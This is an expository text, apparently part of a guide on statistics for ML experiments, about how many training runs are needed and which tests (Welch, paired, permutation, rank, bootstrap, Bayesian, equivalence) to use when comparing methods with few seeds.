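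The test on the accuracy scale compares the models by how many points B gains on average, while the test on the logarithmic scale compares them by the factor by which B reduces the error, estimated here at four. The factor is often the more sensible measure when accuracy is near 100%, but the logarithm is undefined if a run makes no errors. Taking logarithms also doesn't fix a distribution with collapsed runs, because the runs still form two clusters on any scale.

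Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, because the choice can move a p-value from 0.18 to 0.07, or across the 0.05 threshold in other data.

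## How many runs are needed

The number of runs needed per arm depends on the per-run standard deviation, the smallest difference worth detecting, the false positive rate and the power. Researchers usually set the false positive rate at 5% and the power at 80%, so the run count then depends only on the standard deviation and the difference.

### The planning formula

Suppose both models have n runs and the same true standard deviation σ. The observed difference in means then varies around the true difference Δ with a standard error of σ√(2/n). If σ were known, a difference would be significant in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

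If Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of the threshold half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

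where z₁ is 1.96 for the significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for the power. With these values, n is about 15.7 divided by the square of the relative effect size Δ/σ. Raising the power to 90% changes 15.7 to 21, and lowering the significance level to 0.01 changes it to 23. If the two methods have different spreads, σ₁² + σ₂² takes the place of 2σ².

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, because the standard error must also be half as large and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

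The formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference. Showing that two methods perform equally well requires a different calculation. Knopov and Shvai's calculation gave 12 runs per method for an equivalence margin of 0.01.

### Correcting for small arms

Because the critical value is higher than 1.96 when n is small, the usual correction replaces both z values with the matching values of the t distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. Since these depend on n, the simplest method is to try n = 2, 3, 4 and so on until n is large enough:

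```python
from scipy.stats import t

def runs_per_arm(diff, sigma, alpha=0.05, power=0.8):
    n = 2
    while True:
        df = 2 * n - 2
        c = t.ppf(1 - alpha / 2, df) + t.ppf(power, df)
        if n >= 2 * (c * sigma / diff) ** 2:
            return n
        n += 1
```

The correction raises the required number of runs per arm from 16 to 17 at a relative effect size of 1, and from 63 to 64 at 0.5. Adding one run per arm to the simple formula's result is therefore a good shortcut, except when the arms are very small. At an effect size of 2, for example, the simple formula gives 4 runs per arm and the corrected one gives 6.

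Skipping the correction can lead to planning too few seeds. Reveron-Fonseca used the uncorrected formula to plan comparisons in which each seed trains both agents, and got 11 seeds for a 10-point gap and 3 for a 20-point gap. With three seeds, a t-test on the differences has only 2 degrees of freedom and would detect the 20-point gap about 37% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes five seeds.

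In 2019, Colas and colleagues measured the power of Welch's test by simulation. They drew normally distributed scores with equal spreads and ran 10,000 experiments for each combination.

| Runs per arm | Effect size 0.5 | Effect size 1 | Effect size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 11.5% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 26.9% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 18.6% | 55.3% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 34.0% | 86.2% | Over 99.9% (calculated, not simulated) |

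With three runs per arm, the test has 4.6% power to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. This is barely above its false positive rate of about 3.5%, so the experiment is almost uninformative about improvements of that size. According to the text of the same paper, an effect size of 2 takes slightly more than ten runs, but the simulated figures show that five are nearly enough.

Many published comparisons fall in the top rows of this table. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the deep reinforcement learning papers at a major 2022 machine-learning conference. Of the 18 that tested on a standard set of simulated robots, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

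### Run counts from recent studies

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured a per-run standard deviation of about 5 percentage points when using rewards to train language models further. With that standard deviation, the simple formula gives 16 runs per arm for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain, and the correction adds one run to each. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in this field come from far fewer runs than they need. One table caption in the book calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, but this contradicts the book's formula, because the relative effect size is 1 and the power with three runs per arm would be about 12%.

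The other way to reduce the number of runs is to reduce σ, which can take less compute. Verma found that σ was about a third as large when the model's weights were stored in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut one planned comparison from 56 runs per arm to about 7. But a result from 4-bit training may not hold at 16 bits, and Verma had to retract an earlier claim of equal quality because it rested on a single seed.

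The number of runs needed also varies between measures taken on the same runs. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured how unequally it served different groups of speakers. One measure was the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group. They calculated that detecting a change of 0.5 in this ratio would take 3 seeds per configuration for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 94 for accent.

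They warn that these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and that 94 should be read as "more than anyone will train". The warning is justified, because if scores are normally distributed, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times an estimate from six runs, so the 94 could be anything from about 37 to 560. The small numbers also need the correction for the t distribution, which turns 3 into 4 and 5 into 6. Their main measure is the gap between those two error rates divided by the overall error rate. For a change of 0.5 in that measure across ethnic groups, the formula gave one seed, which is too few to calculate a standard deviation, and the correction raises it to three.

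Training on about twice as much speech reduced the number of seeds needed for the ethnicity ratio from five to one, so a σ measured in one training set-up may be wrong for another.

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, found afterward that they had too few runs. They trained vision models to estimate surface orientation and scored each run by the largest error an automated search could find. With five seeds per method, their new method had the lowest average error, but its lead over three of the four baselines was not significant. One of the new method's runs had an error of 44 degrees, while the other four were between 19 and 28.

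They then simulated experiments by resampling the observed scores and making the baseline's errors 1.5 times as large. Their rank-based Mann–Whitney test detected this difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. When they trained fifteen seeds, all four comparisons were significant, with p-values of at most 0.002. Power estimates from resampling five scores are unreliable, but here the spread rose only from 11 degrees with five seeds to 12 with fifteen.

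### Why a small pilot misleads

The formula needs a value for σ, which researchers usually estimate from a pilot, a small set of runs done before the main experiment. The pilot variance s² equals σ² on average, but most pilots underestimate σ² and a few overestimate it by a lot. With five normally distributed runs, s is below σ about 59% of the time and below 0.6σ in about one pilot in six.

Colas and colleagues (2018) give an example of how such a pilot can lead to too few runs. Detecting a difference of 0.9σ with 80% power takes 17 runs per arm. If the five-run pilot estimates the standard deviation at 0.6σ for both methods, the same calculation gives 7 runs per arm, and the real power is about 48%. These figures are for a one-sided test. A two-sided test needs about 21 runs per arm and has about 34% power with 7. The example is pessimistic because both methods' estimates have to be too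 low at once. If the planner pools the two variances, the combined estimate is that low in about 6% of pilots.

A larger pilot gives a better estimate of σ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about 10 seeds, while Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, and then more runs than the calculation gives. This is hard to do with expensive models, because a 20-run pilot would be larger than the whole experiment many researchers can afford. Twenty runs of each method already give 86% power at an effect size of 1. If the set-up hasn't changed, earlier runs of the baseline give more information about σ without any new training.

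The alternative is to plan on a value that σ² is unlikely to exceed. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, a paper on medical trials, gives the formula for this upper confidence bound:

upper bound = s² × k / χ²

Here k is the number of degrees of freedom behind s², and χ² is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom falls below with probability 1 − X, where X is the chosen confidence level. The statistician Browne recommended 80%, at which at least 80% of studies planned this way should reach their intended power. Others have used 95%. A 50% bound would correct only the tendency of s to be too low. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, a simulation study of pilot trials, reports that the main study would then have its planned power only half the time.

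The run count is proportional to σ², so the bound simply multiplies it. These are the factors when the pilot has both arms and the planner pools their variances:

| Pilot runs per arm | Factor at 80% | Factor at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In the example from Colas and colleagues, the 80% bound would raise the plan from 7 runs to 11, and the 95% bound would raise it to the correct 17. The drawback is that most studies will do more runs than they need, because their pilots did not underestimate the variation between runs as badly.

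A pilot estimates Δ even less reliably. To compare two DDPG variants, Colas and colleagues set Δ to the difference in their pilot, 1,382 points of reward, and calculated that they needed 10 runs per arm for a one-sided test. But the 95% interval from that pilot ran from −360 to 3,130. If the true difference were 691, they would have needed four times as many runs. Setting Δ to the smallest improvement that would matter in practice is better and requires no data.

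### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

Underpowered experiments miss real improvements, and when they do give a significant result, they usually overestimate the difference. With five runs per arm and equal sample standard deviations s, the observed difference must exceed 1.46s to be significant. If the true difference is 1σ, an experiment that estimates both the difference and σ accurately will not reach significance. A significant result then requires the observed difference to be too large by chance, or s to be too small.

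The size of this exaggeration follows from how fast the power rises with the effect size. For a true effect size of 1, the simulated power of Welch's test implies roughly these averages among significant results:

| Runs per arm | Average significant estimate, as a multiple of the true difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.1 |

With Verma's standard deviation of 5 points, a method that is truly 5 points better would appear about 10 points better on average in three-run comparisons that reach significance. If the method were truly 2.5 points better (an effect size of 0.5), about one significant result in ten would show the worse method ahead.

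If researchers report only significant results, the published improvements will be larger than the real ones, and anyone who plans a replication around a published one will choose too few runs. This bias disappears if researchers report every comparison with its interval. In the five-seed experiment by Nugent and Deng, the error of the strongest conventional baseline was 1.40 times that of the new method, and the difference was not significant. With fifteen seeds, the ratio was 1.35.

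### Adding seeds until the result is significant

A researcher who gets p = 0.08 with five runs per arm will be tempted to add a few more seeds and test again, but would probably have stopped at p = 0.03. Retesting only non-significant results raises the false positive rate, because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck, while a significant result is never retested.

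If two methods are truly equal, the first test at the 0.05 level has a 5% false positive rate. The second test reuses some of the same runs, so it raises the total by less than 5 percentage points. For normally distributed scores with a known σ, testing after each of several equal batches gives a total false positive rate of about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Welch's test on small arms will give somewhat different figures, but the total still rises with each added test. If a researcher keeps adding runs and retesting without limit, the test is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually.

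Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the difference, because the experiment ends at a moment when the gap happens to look large.

Nugent and Deng also ran more seeds after a disappointing result. If the fifteen seeds were all new, their test is valid by itself. Even if they included the original five, p-values of at most 0.002 are far below 0.025, a safe threshold for two tests. In general, dividing 0.05 by the planned number of tests keeps the total false positive rate at or below 5%, but it loses some power because the tests share data.

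### AdaStop: adding runs in stages

Medical researchers have long used group sequential tests, which allow a fixed number of interim analyses and divide the permitted error among them. AdaStop, by Mathieu and colleagues, applies the idea to training runs without assuming normal scores. Before starting, the researcher chooses the number of runs per method in each stage, N, and the maximum number of stages, K. Each stage then works as follows:

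1. Train each method N more times.
2. Add up all the scores of each method so far and take the difference between the totals.
3. Shuffle the method labels within each stage's batch of scores and recalculate the difference. Repeat this for every possible shuffle, or for several thousand random ones.
4. Stop and declare a difference if the real one is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The threshold allows each stage about 0.05/K of the total error, and the calculation leaves out shuffles that would already have stopped the experiment earlier.
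5. Otherwise, go on to the next stage, or end without finding a difference after stage K.

If the methods are identical, shuffling the labels does not change the distribution of the results, so the chance of a false positive across all the stages combined is at most 5%.

Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on real SAC and TD3 scores from Colas and colleagues. With four runs per stage and up to five stages, it detected the difference between the two algorithms 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per method on average, while a fixed design needed 15 to reach 80%. An unlucky experiment can take 20 runs per method. AdaStop saves many more runs when one method is far better. In a comparison of four algorithms on Half-Cheetah, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from the others. When two methods perform about the same, AdaStop normally uses the whole budget.

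The stages can't be too small. With two runs per method, there are only three distinct ways to divide the four scores, so no result can be rare enough to stop the experiment at the first stage. With five runs per method in each of six stages, the experiment can stop at the first stage only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Mathieu and colleagues advise choosing the number of runs per stage (N) and the number of stages (K) so that the maximum is at least 30 runs per method, although many experiments will end sooner.

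The 5% guarantee applies when the methods' scores have the same distribution, and is only approximate when the distributions have the same mean but different shapes. In simulations with five stages and five runs per stage, the false positive rate rose to nearly 10% when one method's scores had two widely separated peaks. It reached 20% when one method scored far higher in one run out of ten and slightly lower in the rest, with the same mean.

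## Paired runs and other tests

Researchers can shrink the standard error of a difference by training more runs, or by matching each run of method A with a run of method B that shares some of its randomness, such as the initial weights, and analysing the difference within each pair. The subtraction cancels any random effect that the two runs have in common.

### The paired t-test

For n pairs, let d̄ be the average of the differences and s_d their standard deviation. The confidence interval is

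d̄ ± c × s_d/√n

where c comes from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is Student's one-sample test applied to the differences, with zero as the fixed number. It estimates only one spread, so unequal variances are no longer a problem, and the normality assumption applies to the differences instead of the scores.

Suppose the ten invented scores came from five seeds that both methods shared, in the order listed. B's lead on each seed is then 3, 3, 0, 2 and 2 points. The average lead is still 2, but its standard error falls from 1.14 to 0.55. Although the critical value rises from 2.33 to 2.78, the interval narrows from [−0.7, 4.7] to [0.5, 3.5], and the p-value drops from 0.12 to 0.022. In SciPy, `stats.ttest_rel(b, a)` runs this paired t-test.

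The pairs have to come from the design of the experiment. Sorting both arms from lowest to highest before pairing them gives p = 0.003 for the same ten numbers, because sorting creates a correlation that the training runs did not have.

### How much correlation pays for the lost degrees of freedom

If both methods have per-run standard deviation σ and matched runs have correlation ρ, the variance of one difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The margin of the paired interval is then c(n − 1) × σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), where c(n − 1) is the critical value for n − 1 degrees of freedom. Student's unpaired test has a margin of c(2n − 2) × σ√(2/n). The paired margin is smaller when

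ρ > 1 − [c(2n − 2)/c(n − 1)]²

| Runs per arm | Critical value, paired | Critical value, unpaired | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 4.30 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

Welch's interval is usually a little wider than Student's, so a paired interval needs slightly less correlation to be narrower than Welch's. Pairing has little downside with ten or more pairs, but with three it helps only if the correlation is strong. In de Winter's simulations of three pairs and a true difference of two standard deviations, the paired test reached 80% power only when the correlation was above 0.8. At zero correlation its power is about 29%, compared with 37% for Welch's test and 46% for Student's on the same six runs.

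### When two runs with the same seed have anything in common

Two programs can get different random values from the same seed. If the new method has an extra layer, or draws one more random number before it shuffles the data, seed 42 gives it different initial weights or a different data order from the baseline. To make the runs share randomness, a researcher can use separate random number generators for the initial weights and the data order, and check that both methods start from identical values.

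Knopov and Shvai examined two training methods, each run with seeds 42 and 123. They correlated the per-image test scores from a run of one method with those from a run of the other. The correlation was 0.878 when the runs shared a seed and 0.876 when they did not. The shared seed added almost nothing, and nearly all the agreement came from the images, since some are hard for every model.

Even when two methods start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, their scores may not move together across seeds. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, tested a way to save computation by no longer training on images whose loss has settled. Their code set the seed once, before building the model and loading the data, so the new method and ordinary training shared initial weights and data order. They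 published the accuracy for each of three seeds in several settings. In seven of these settings, the correlations between the two methods' accuracies work out to 0.95, 0.61, 0.49, 0.00, −0.80, −0.97 and −1.00.

Three pairs are too few to tell whether the correlation changes from setting to setting or whether pairing was worthwhile, because three pairs of unrelated normal scores have a correlation beyond ±0.95 about a fifth of the time. Pairing did make a large difference to the intervals. In the setting with a correlation of 0.95, the margin on the accuracy difference is ±0.41 points with pairing and ±0.60 with Welch's test. In the setting with a correlation of −1.00, it is ±0.41 with pairing and ±0.20 with Welch's test.

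A shared pretrained model is a more dependable source of correlation. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning the same 25 MultiBERTs models, and the matched runs had a correlation of 0.48 on SST-2. By the formula above, pairing makes that interval about a quarter narrower. They also compared small image classifiers trained from scratch, with ten matched seeds each, and found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but pairing did not help here. Knopov and Shvai calculated that a future equivalence test would need 18 and 14 pairs with matched designs, but only 14 and 10 runs per method with separate seeds.

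Ignoring a negative correlation between paired runs makes Welch's interval too narrow, and ignoring a positive one makes it too wide. With three to five runs, the simplest way to avoid this is to give every run its own seed and use Welch's test. Pairing is better when the methods share a pretrained model, or when earlier experiments have shown a strong correlation. Researchers have to choose between the two approaches before they see the scores.

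### Permutation and sign-flip tests

A permutation test reassigns the labels A and B among the scores in every possible way and calculates the difference in means each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, so the test doesn't need the t distribution. Mathieu and colleagues use permutation tests at each stage of AdaStop.

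The ten invented scores can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. In 40 of these, the gap is 2 points or more, so p = 0.16. Twenty of those 40 have a gap of exactly 2 points, and a program that left out these ties would report p = 0.08.

A sign-flip test does the same for pairs. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of its difference, so n pairs have 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. For the five paired differences, the sign-flip test gives p = 0.125, and the paired t-test gives p = 0.022.

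Neither test assumes a normal distribution, but with few runs there are so few ways to divide them between the two methods that the p-value can't get very small. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the actual division and the one with the methods swapped both count toward the p-value.

| Runs per arm | Smallest p, permutation test | Smallest p, sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|
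| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

An exact permutation test therefore needs at least four runs per arm to reach significance at the 0.05 level, and a sign-flip test needs at least six pairs. Shoeb and colleagues ran into this limit with the sign test, which only counts how many differences are positive. On one benchmark, their method skipped 57.7 percentage points more of the training updates than ordinary training did. That gap was about 1,500 times the standard deviation of the differences, but the sign test gave p = 0.25. The paired t-interval, from 57.6 to 57.8 points, is far more informative.

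rlberry's *Adaptive hypothesis testing for comparison of RL agents with AdaStop*, a guide for users of a reinforcement learning library, describes AdaStop as especially suited to very small samples. That is true only because AdaStop can add runs. With five stages of four runs each, the first stage has a threshold of about 0.01, and the smallest p it can reach is 0.029, so no experiment can stop before the second stage.

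Colas and colleagues reported in 2019 that the permutation test rejected too often with few runs per arm, and advised against using it with fewer than ten runs. In their simulations with two runs per arm, it detected a difference of half a standard deviation 30.0% of the time and a difference of one standard deviation 46.1% of the time. An exact test with two runs per arm can never reject, so the excess rejections must come from how the test was calculated.

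The percentages suggest that the test mishandled ties. The chance that both runs of the better method beat both runs of the other is 29.9% for the smaller difference and 46.3% for the larger one. The paper's rule was to reject if more than 95% of the shuffled differences fell below the real one. When both runs of one method beat both runs of the other, a third of the shuffles reproduce the real difference. If the program counts those ties as "below", the share is 100% and the test rejects, which gives a false positive rate of one third when the methods are identical. With three runs per arm, the same mistake gives a false positive rate of 10%.

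The advice to avoid permutation tests below ten runs is therefore too strict. When the methods are identical, an exact test that counts ties properly keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% at any sample size. With five runs per arm, even the flawed version had about the same power as Student's test.

### Rank tests

The Mann–Whitney test replaces the scores with their ranks. It counts how many of the possible A–B pairs have a higher score for B, so an extreme score has no more influence than any other top score. In an earlier example, changing one of method B's three scores to an outlier raised Welch's p-value from 0.006 to 0.20. The exact Mann–Whitney p-value is 0.10 with or without the outlier, which is the lowest possible with three runs per method.

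Some researchers run an ordinary t-test on the ranks instead. With three runs per arm, this gives p = 0.021 when every run of one method beats every run of the other, although identical methods would produce such a result with probability 0.10. De Winter's simulations confirm this, with a false positive rate of 9.9%. With two runs per arm, the rank t-test never rejects.

Rank tests have more power than Welch's test when scores are skewed and arms are larger. In simulations by Colas and colleagues with 20 runs per arm and two lognormal distributions of the same shape, Mann–Whitney detected a shift of half a standard deviation 63% of the time, compared with 40% for Welch's test. With five runs per arm, the rates were 13% and 12%.

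Rank tests lose this advantage when the two methods' score distributions have different shapes. Colas and colleagues compared a normal and a lognormal distribution with the same median, and the rank tests' false positive rate was high and grew with the number of runs. Even when the medians are equal, a random run of one method can beat a random run of the other more than half the time, and rank tests detect this more reliably with larger samples. This may help someone judge which method is more likely to win a single head-to-head run, but it doesn't show which has the higher average score.

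### Why the bootstrap is too confident

The bootstrap treats the n observed scores as if they were every score the method could produce. Their variance is then Σ(x − x̄)²/n, with n in the denominator instead of n − 1. The variance of the resampled means is therefore too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. This factor is 1/2 with two runs, 2/3 with three and 4/5 with five.

The percentile interval is the middle 95% of the resampled differences. Unlike a t interval, it also does not widen to allow for uncertainty in the spread. With five runs per arm, it extends roughly 1.96 × √0.8 = 1.75 standard errors on either side, while a t interval extends about 2.31. For normal scores, that gives a false positive rate of about 12%, close to the 10% that Colas and colleagues found in their 42 DDPG runs. Their 2019 guide advises against the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs per arm.

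With two runs per arm, resampling an arm gives its lower score twice with probability 1/4 and its higher score twice with probability 1/4. The most extreme difference in each direction therefore has probability 1/16, or 6.25%. The bootstrap interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from B's lower score minus A's higher score to B's higher score minus A's lower score.

This interval contains zero only when the two arms' ranges overlap. If both arms have the same distribution, the ranges do not overlap in two of the six equally likely orderings of the four runs, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true difference of zero one time in three. Resampling the test items as well, as Knopov and Shvai did, widens the interval, but in their least favourable simulation it contained the true difference only 73% of the time with two runs.

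### A decision rule that three seeds can never satisfy

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends a protocol for judging gains of one or two percentage points on a small budget. Researchers train the baseline and the new method on the same seeds. They call an improvement significant only if a bootstrap interval for the average difference lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05.

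Du tested the protocol with three seeds on two image data sets and one set of news headlines, and reports that it "never declares significance". The smallest possible p-value from three pairs is 0.25, so the result would be the same even for a gain of 50 points, though Du presents it as deliberate caution. (Some of the published values are 0.24 because the program samples the sign patterns at random.) The protocol needs at least six seeds to declare significance, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 0.0625, although Du writes that it can detect moderate effects with five or more.

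Dropping the sign-flip condition, which Du mentions as an option, would make the rule too lenient. With three pairs, the ordinary bootstrap interval starts at the smallest difference, so it lies above zero whenever all three differences are positive. That happens in one out of eight experiments when the two methods are equally good. Du's version adjusts the interval for bias and skewness, but it still can't extend beyond the observed differences.

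The experiments also don't establish that Welch's test, which Du calls optimistic, was wrong. In the largest headline experiment, the new method gained 1.03 points with a Welch's p-value of 0.003, and that gain may well be real. The control experiments trained the same configuration twice with the same seeds, so every difference was exactly zero. They therefore don't show how often either test reports a difference between equally good methods whose scores vary. A paired t-test on the three differences could have rejected the null hypothesis, and it would have given readers a confidence interval with roughly the right coverage.

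### The Bayesian alternative

Williams recommends Bayesian comparisons instead of p-values. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true difference between the models, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Unlike a p-value, the posterior gives the probability that model B is better than model A.

Williams's version adds a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. The analyst computes the posterior probabilities that A is practically better, that B is practically better, and that the two are practically equivalent, and draws a conclusion only if one of these reaches a threshold such as 95%.

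With a non-informative prior, which favours no particular difference or spread, the posterior for the mean difference is a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on d̄ with scale s_d/√n. Its central 95% interval is the same as the 95% paired t-interval. For the five invented pairs, the posterior probability that B is better by any amount is 98.9%. If differences of less than 1 point don't matter, the probability that B is practically better is 93% and the probability that the methods are equivalent is 7%, so the result is inconclusive.

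The result depends heavily on the equivalence region. Williams suggests a default of ±0.1 s_d when there is no natural scale. For these pairs that is only ±0.12 points, and the probability that B is practically better rises to 98.7%, enough for a verdict. The same default makes equivalence very hard to establish. Even with an observed difference of exactly zero, it takes nearly 400 pairs to put 95% of the posterior inside the region. In Williams's worked example, which compares classifiers on 176 averaged test observations, the region could have contained at most about 81% of the posterior.

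With three runs, a non-informative prior doesn't narrow the interval. An informative prior can, and the most defensible kind is a prior on the noise. If dozens of earlier runs have shown how much scores on this benchmark vary, the standard deviation σ is nearly known, and the critical value for three runs per arm falls from 2.78 towards 1.96.

A prior for the difference itself is more contentious. Suppose the per-run standard deviation is known to be 5 points, as in Verma's reinforcement learning experiments, and B leads by 10 points with three runs of each model. The table shows the result for two normal priors centred on zero.

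| Prior standard deviation of the true difference | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.9 | −1.6 to 5.5 | 86% |
| 10 points | 8.6 | 1.2 to 16.0 | 99% |

With three runs, the answer depends heavily on the prior, as critics object. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed difference, which gets 19% of the weight under the first prior and 86% under the second. With 30 runs per arm, those weights would be 71% and 98%, so people with different priors would disagree much less.

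But leaving out the prior doesn't solve the problem. De Winter gives an example in which half of all tested ideas have no effect and the other half improve the result by one standard deviation. With two runs per arm, only 65% of the significant results are real effects, compared with 95% with 100 runs per arm. Significant gaps from a few runs also tend to be too large. A prior that expects small improvements corrects for this. Its width should be based on the improvements that similar methods have achieved in well-replicated experiments, and the analyst should also show the results for a wider and a narrower prior.

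## Showing that two methods perform equally well

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two methods perform equally well, because a test on a few runs misses most improvements of ordinary size. Smaller experiments miss more, so if a non-significant result were enough, the weakest design would be the easiest way to "show" equality. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, checked 108 articles in a psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

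An experiment can show that the difference between two methods is smaller than some amount that matters, but it cannot show that the difference is exactly zero. That amount is called the equivalence margin, δ. It serves the same purpose as the region of practical equivalence in Williams's Bayesian analysis, and the researcher should fix it before seeing any scores.

### Two one-sided Welch tests

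An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the true means differ by at least δ in one direction or the other. Rejecting it takes two one-sided Welch tests, where d is the observed difference and SE its standard error:

t₁ = (d + δ) / SE, which tests whether the true difference is above −δ

t₂ = (d − δ) / SE, which tests whether the true difference is below δ

Both tests must reach significance at the 0.05 level, so the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of their two p-values. Donald Schuirmann described the method in 1987 for drug makers, who have to show that the body absorbs a generic drug much as it absorbs the original.

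For the ten invented scores, B leads by 2 points with a standard error of 1.14 and 7.6 degrees of freedom. With a margin of 5 points, t₂ is (2 − 5)/1.14 = −2.63, which gives p = 0.016. The first test gives a much smaller p-value, so the two methods are equivalent within 5 points. With a margin of 3 points, p is 0.20 and the experiment settles nothing. In SciPy, the test only needs shifted scores:

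```python
m = 5
p1 = stats.ttest_ind([x + m for x in b], a, equal_var=False,
                     alternative='greater').pvalue
p2 = stats.ttest_ind([x - m for x in b], a, equal_var=False,
                     alternative='less').pvalue
max(p1, p2)   # 0.016
```

The two one-sided tests both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. Here that interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the tests show equivalence within 5 points but not within 3.

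The interval is 90% because each of its ends cuts off 5%, the error rate of one one-sided test. Using two tests doesn't raise the total error rate to 10%, because the true difference can't be above δ and below −δ at once. If B is better by δ or more, wrongly declaring the methods equivalent requires an error in the second test, which happens at most about 5% of the time. A 95% interval would also be valid, but it would cut the error rate to 2.5% and require more runs.

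Whether two methods are equivalent and whether they differ significantly are separate questions, so a comparison can end in four ways. The following results come from Knopov and Shvai, who compared the accuracy of matched runs with an equivalence margin of 1 point.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimizers, small image classifiers | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
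| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Equivalent and significantly different |
| Two learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Significantly different, equivalence not shown |
| One or two million pretraining steps, RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | Undecided |

On SST-2 the interval extends past the margin by 0.01 points, but the same data would show equivalence with a margin of 2 points. The optimizer comparison showed equivalence with ten pairs, but only 3% of the 120 possible sets of three pairs would have.

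### A comparison that could hardly have succeeded

Knopov and Shvai developed their method after an earlier experiment by Knopov failed to show equivalence. The experiment compared a standard and a modified sampling procedure for training a joint energy-based model, an image classifier that also learns what its training images look like. The score was the AUROC for detecting images from outside the training data, which is the probability that the detector rates a random outside image as more unusual than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

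Each method had two runs. The standard sampler scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and the modified one scored 0.7003 and 0.7155, so the modified sampler's mean was higher by 0.0056, with a standard error of 0.0080. An ordinary Welch test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.6, a result many papers would report as "on par".

With a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. The modified sampler's two runs were much further apart than the other method's two runs, which left only 1.21 degrees of freedom. The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so either method could be better by more than the 0.01 margin.

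With two runs per method, the experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. If both methods have the same sample standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference is s, and the 90% interval extends 2.92 s on either side of the observed difference. Even an observed difference of zero would pass the equivalence test only if s were below 0.0034, and the pooled estimate was 0.0080. In a simulation of two identical methods with a standard deviation of 0.0080, about 3% of experiments passed, all of them because the runs happened to be unusually close together.

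### The number of runs for an equivalence claim

The planning formula follows from the same picture. With many runs, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, and all of it must fit inside the margin. If the methods are truly equal, the observed difference can miss on either side, so 80% power allows a 10% failure rate on each. That adds 1.28 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.93 standard errors and solving for n gives

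n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.28)² / δ², or about 17.1 × (σ/δ)²

For the energy-based models, with σ = 0.0080 and a margin of δ = 0.01, the formula gives 11 runs per method, or 12 after correcting for the t distribution. Halving the margin to 0.005 raises the corrected number to 45. Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five runs even when the formula gives fewer, because it is unreliable below that.

Twelve runs per method are enough only if the methods truly perform equally well. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, twelve runs per method would show equivalence 36% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 42 runs per method. The estimate of the spread is also very uncertain, because it comes from two runs of each method. Variances compatible with those four scores give required numbers of runs from 4 to about 430, so 12 is a rough estimate.

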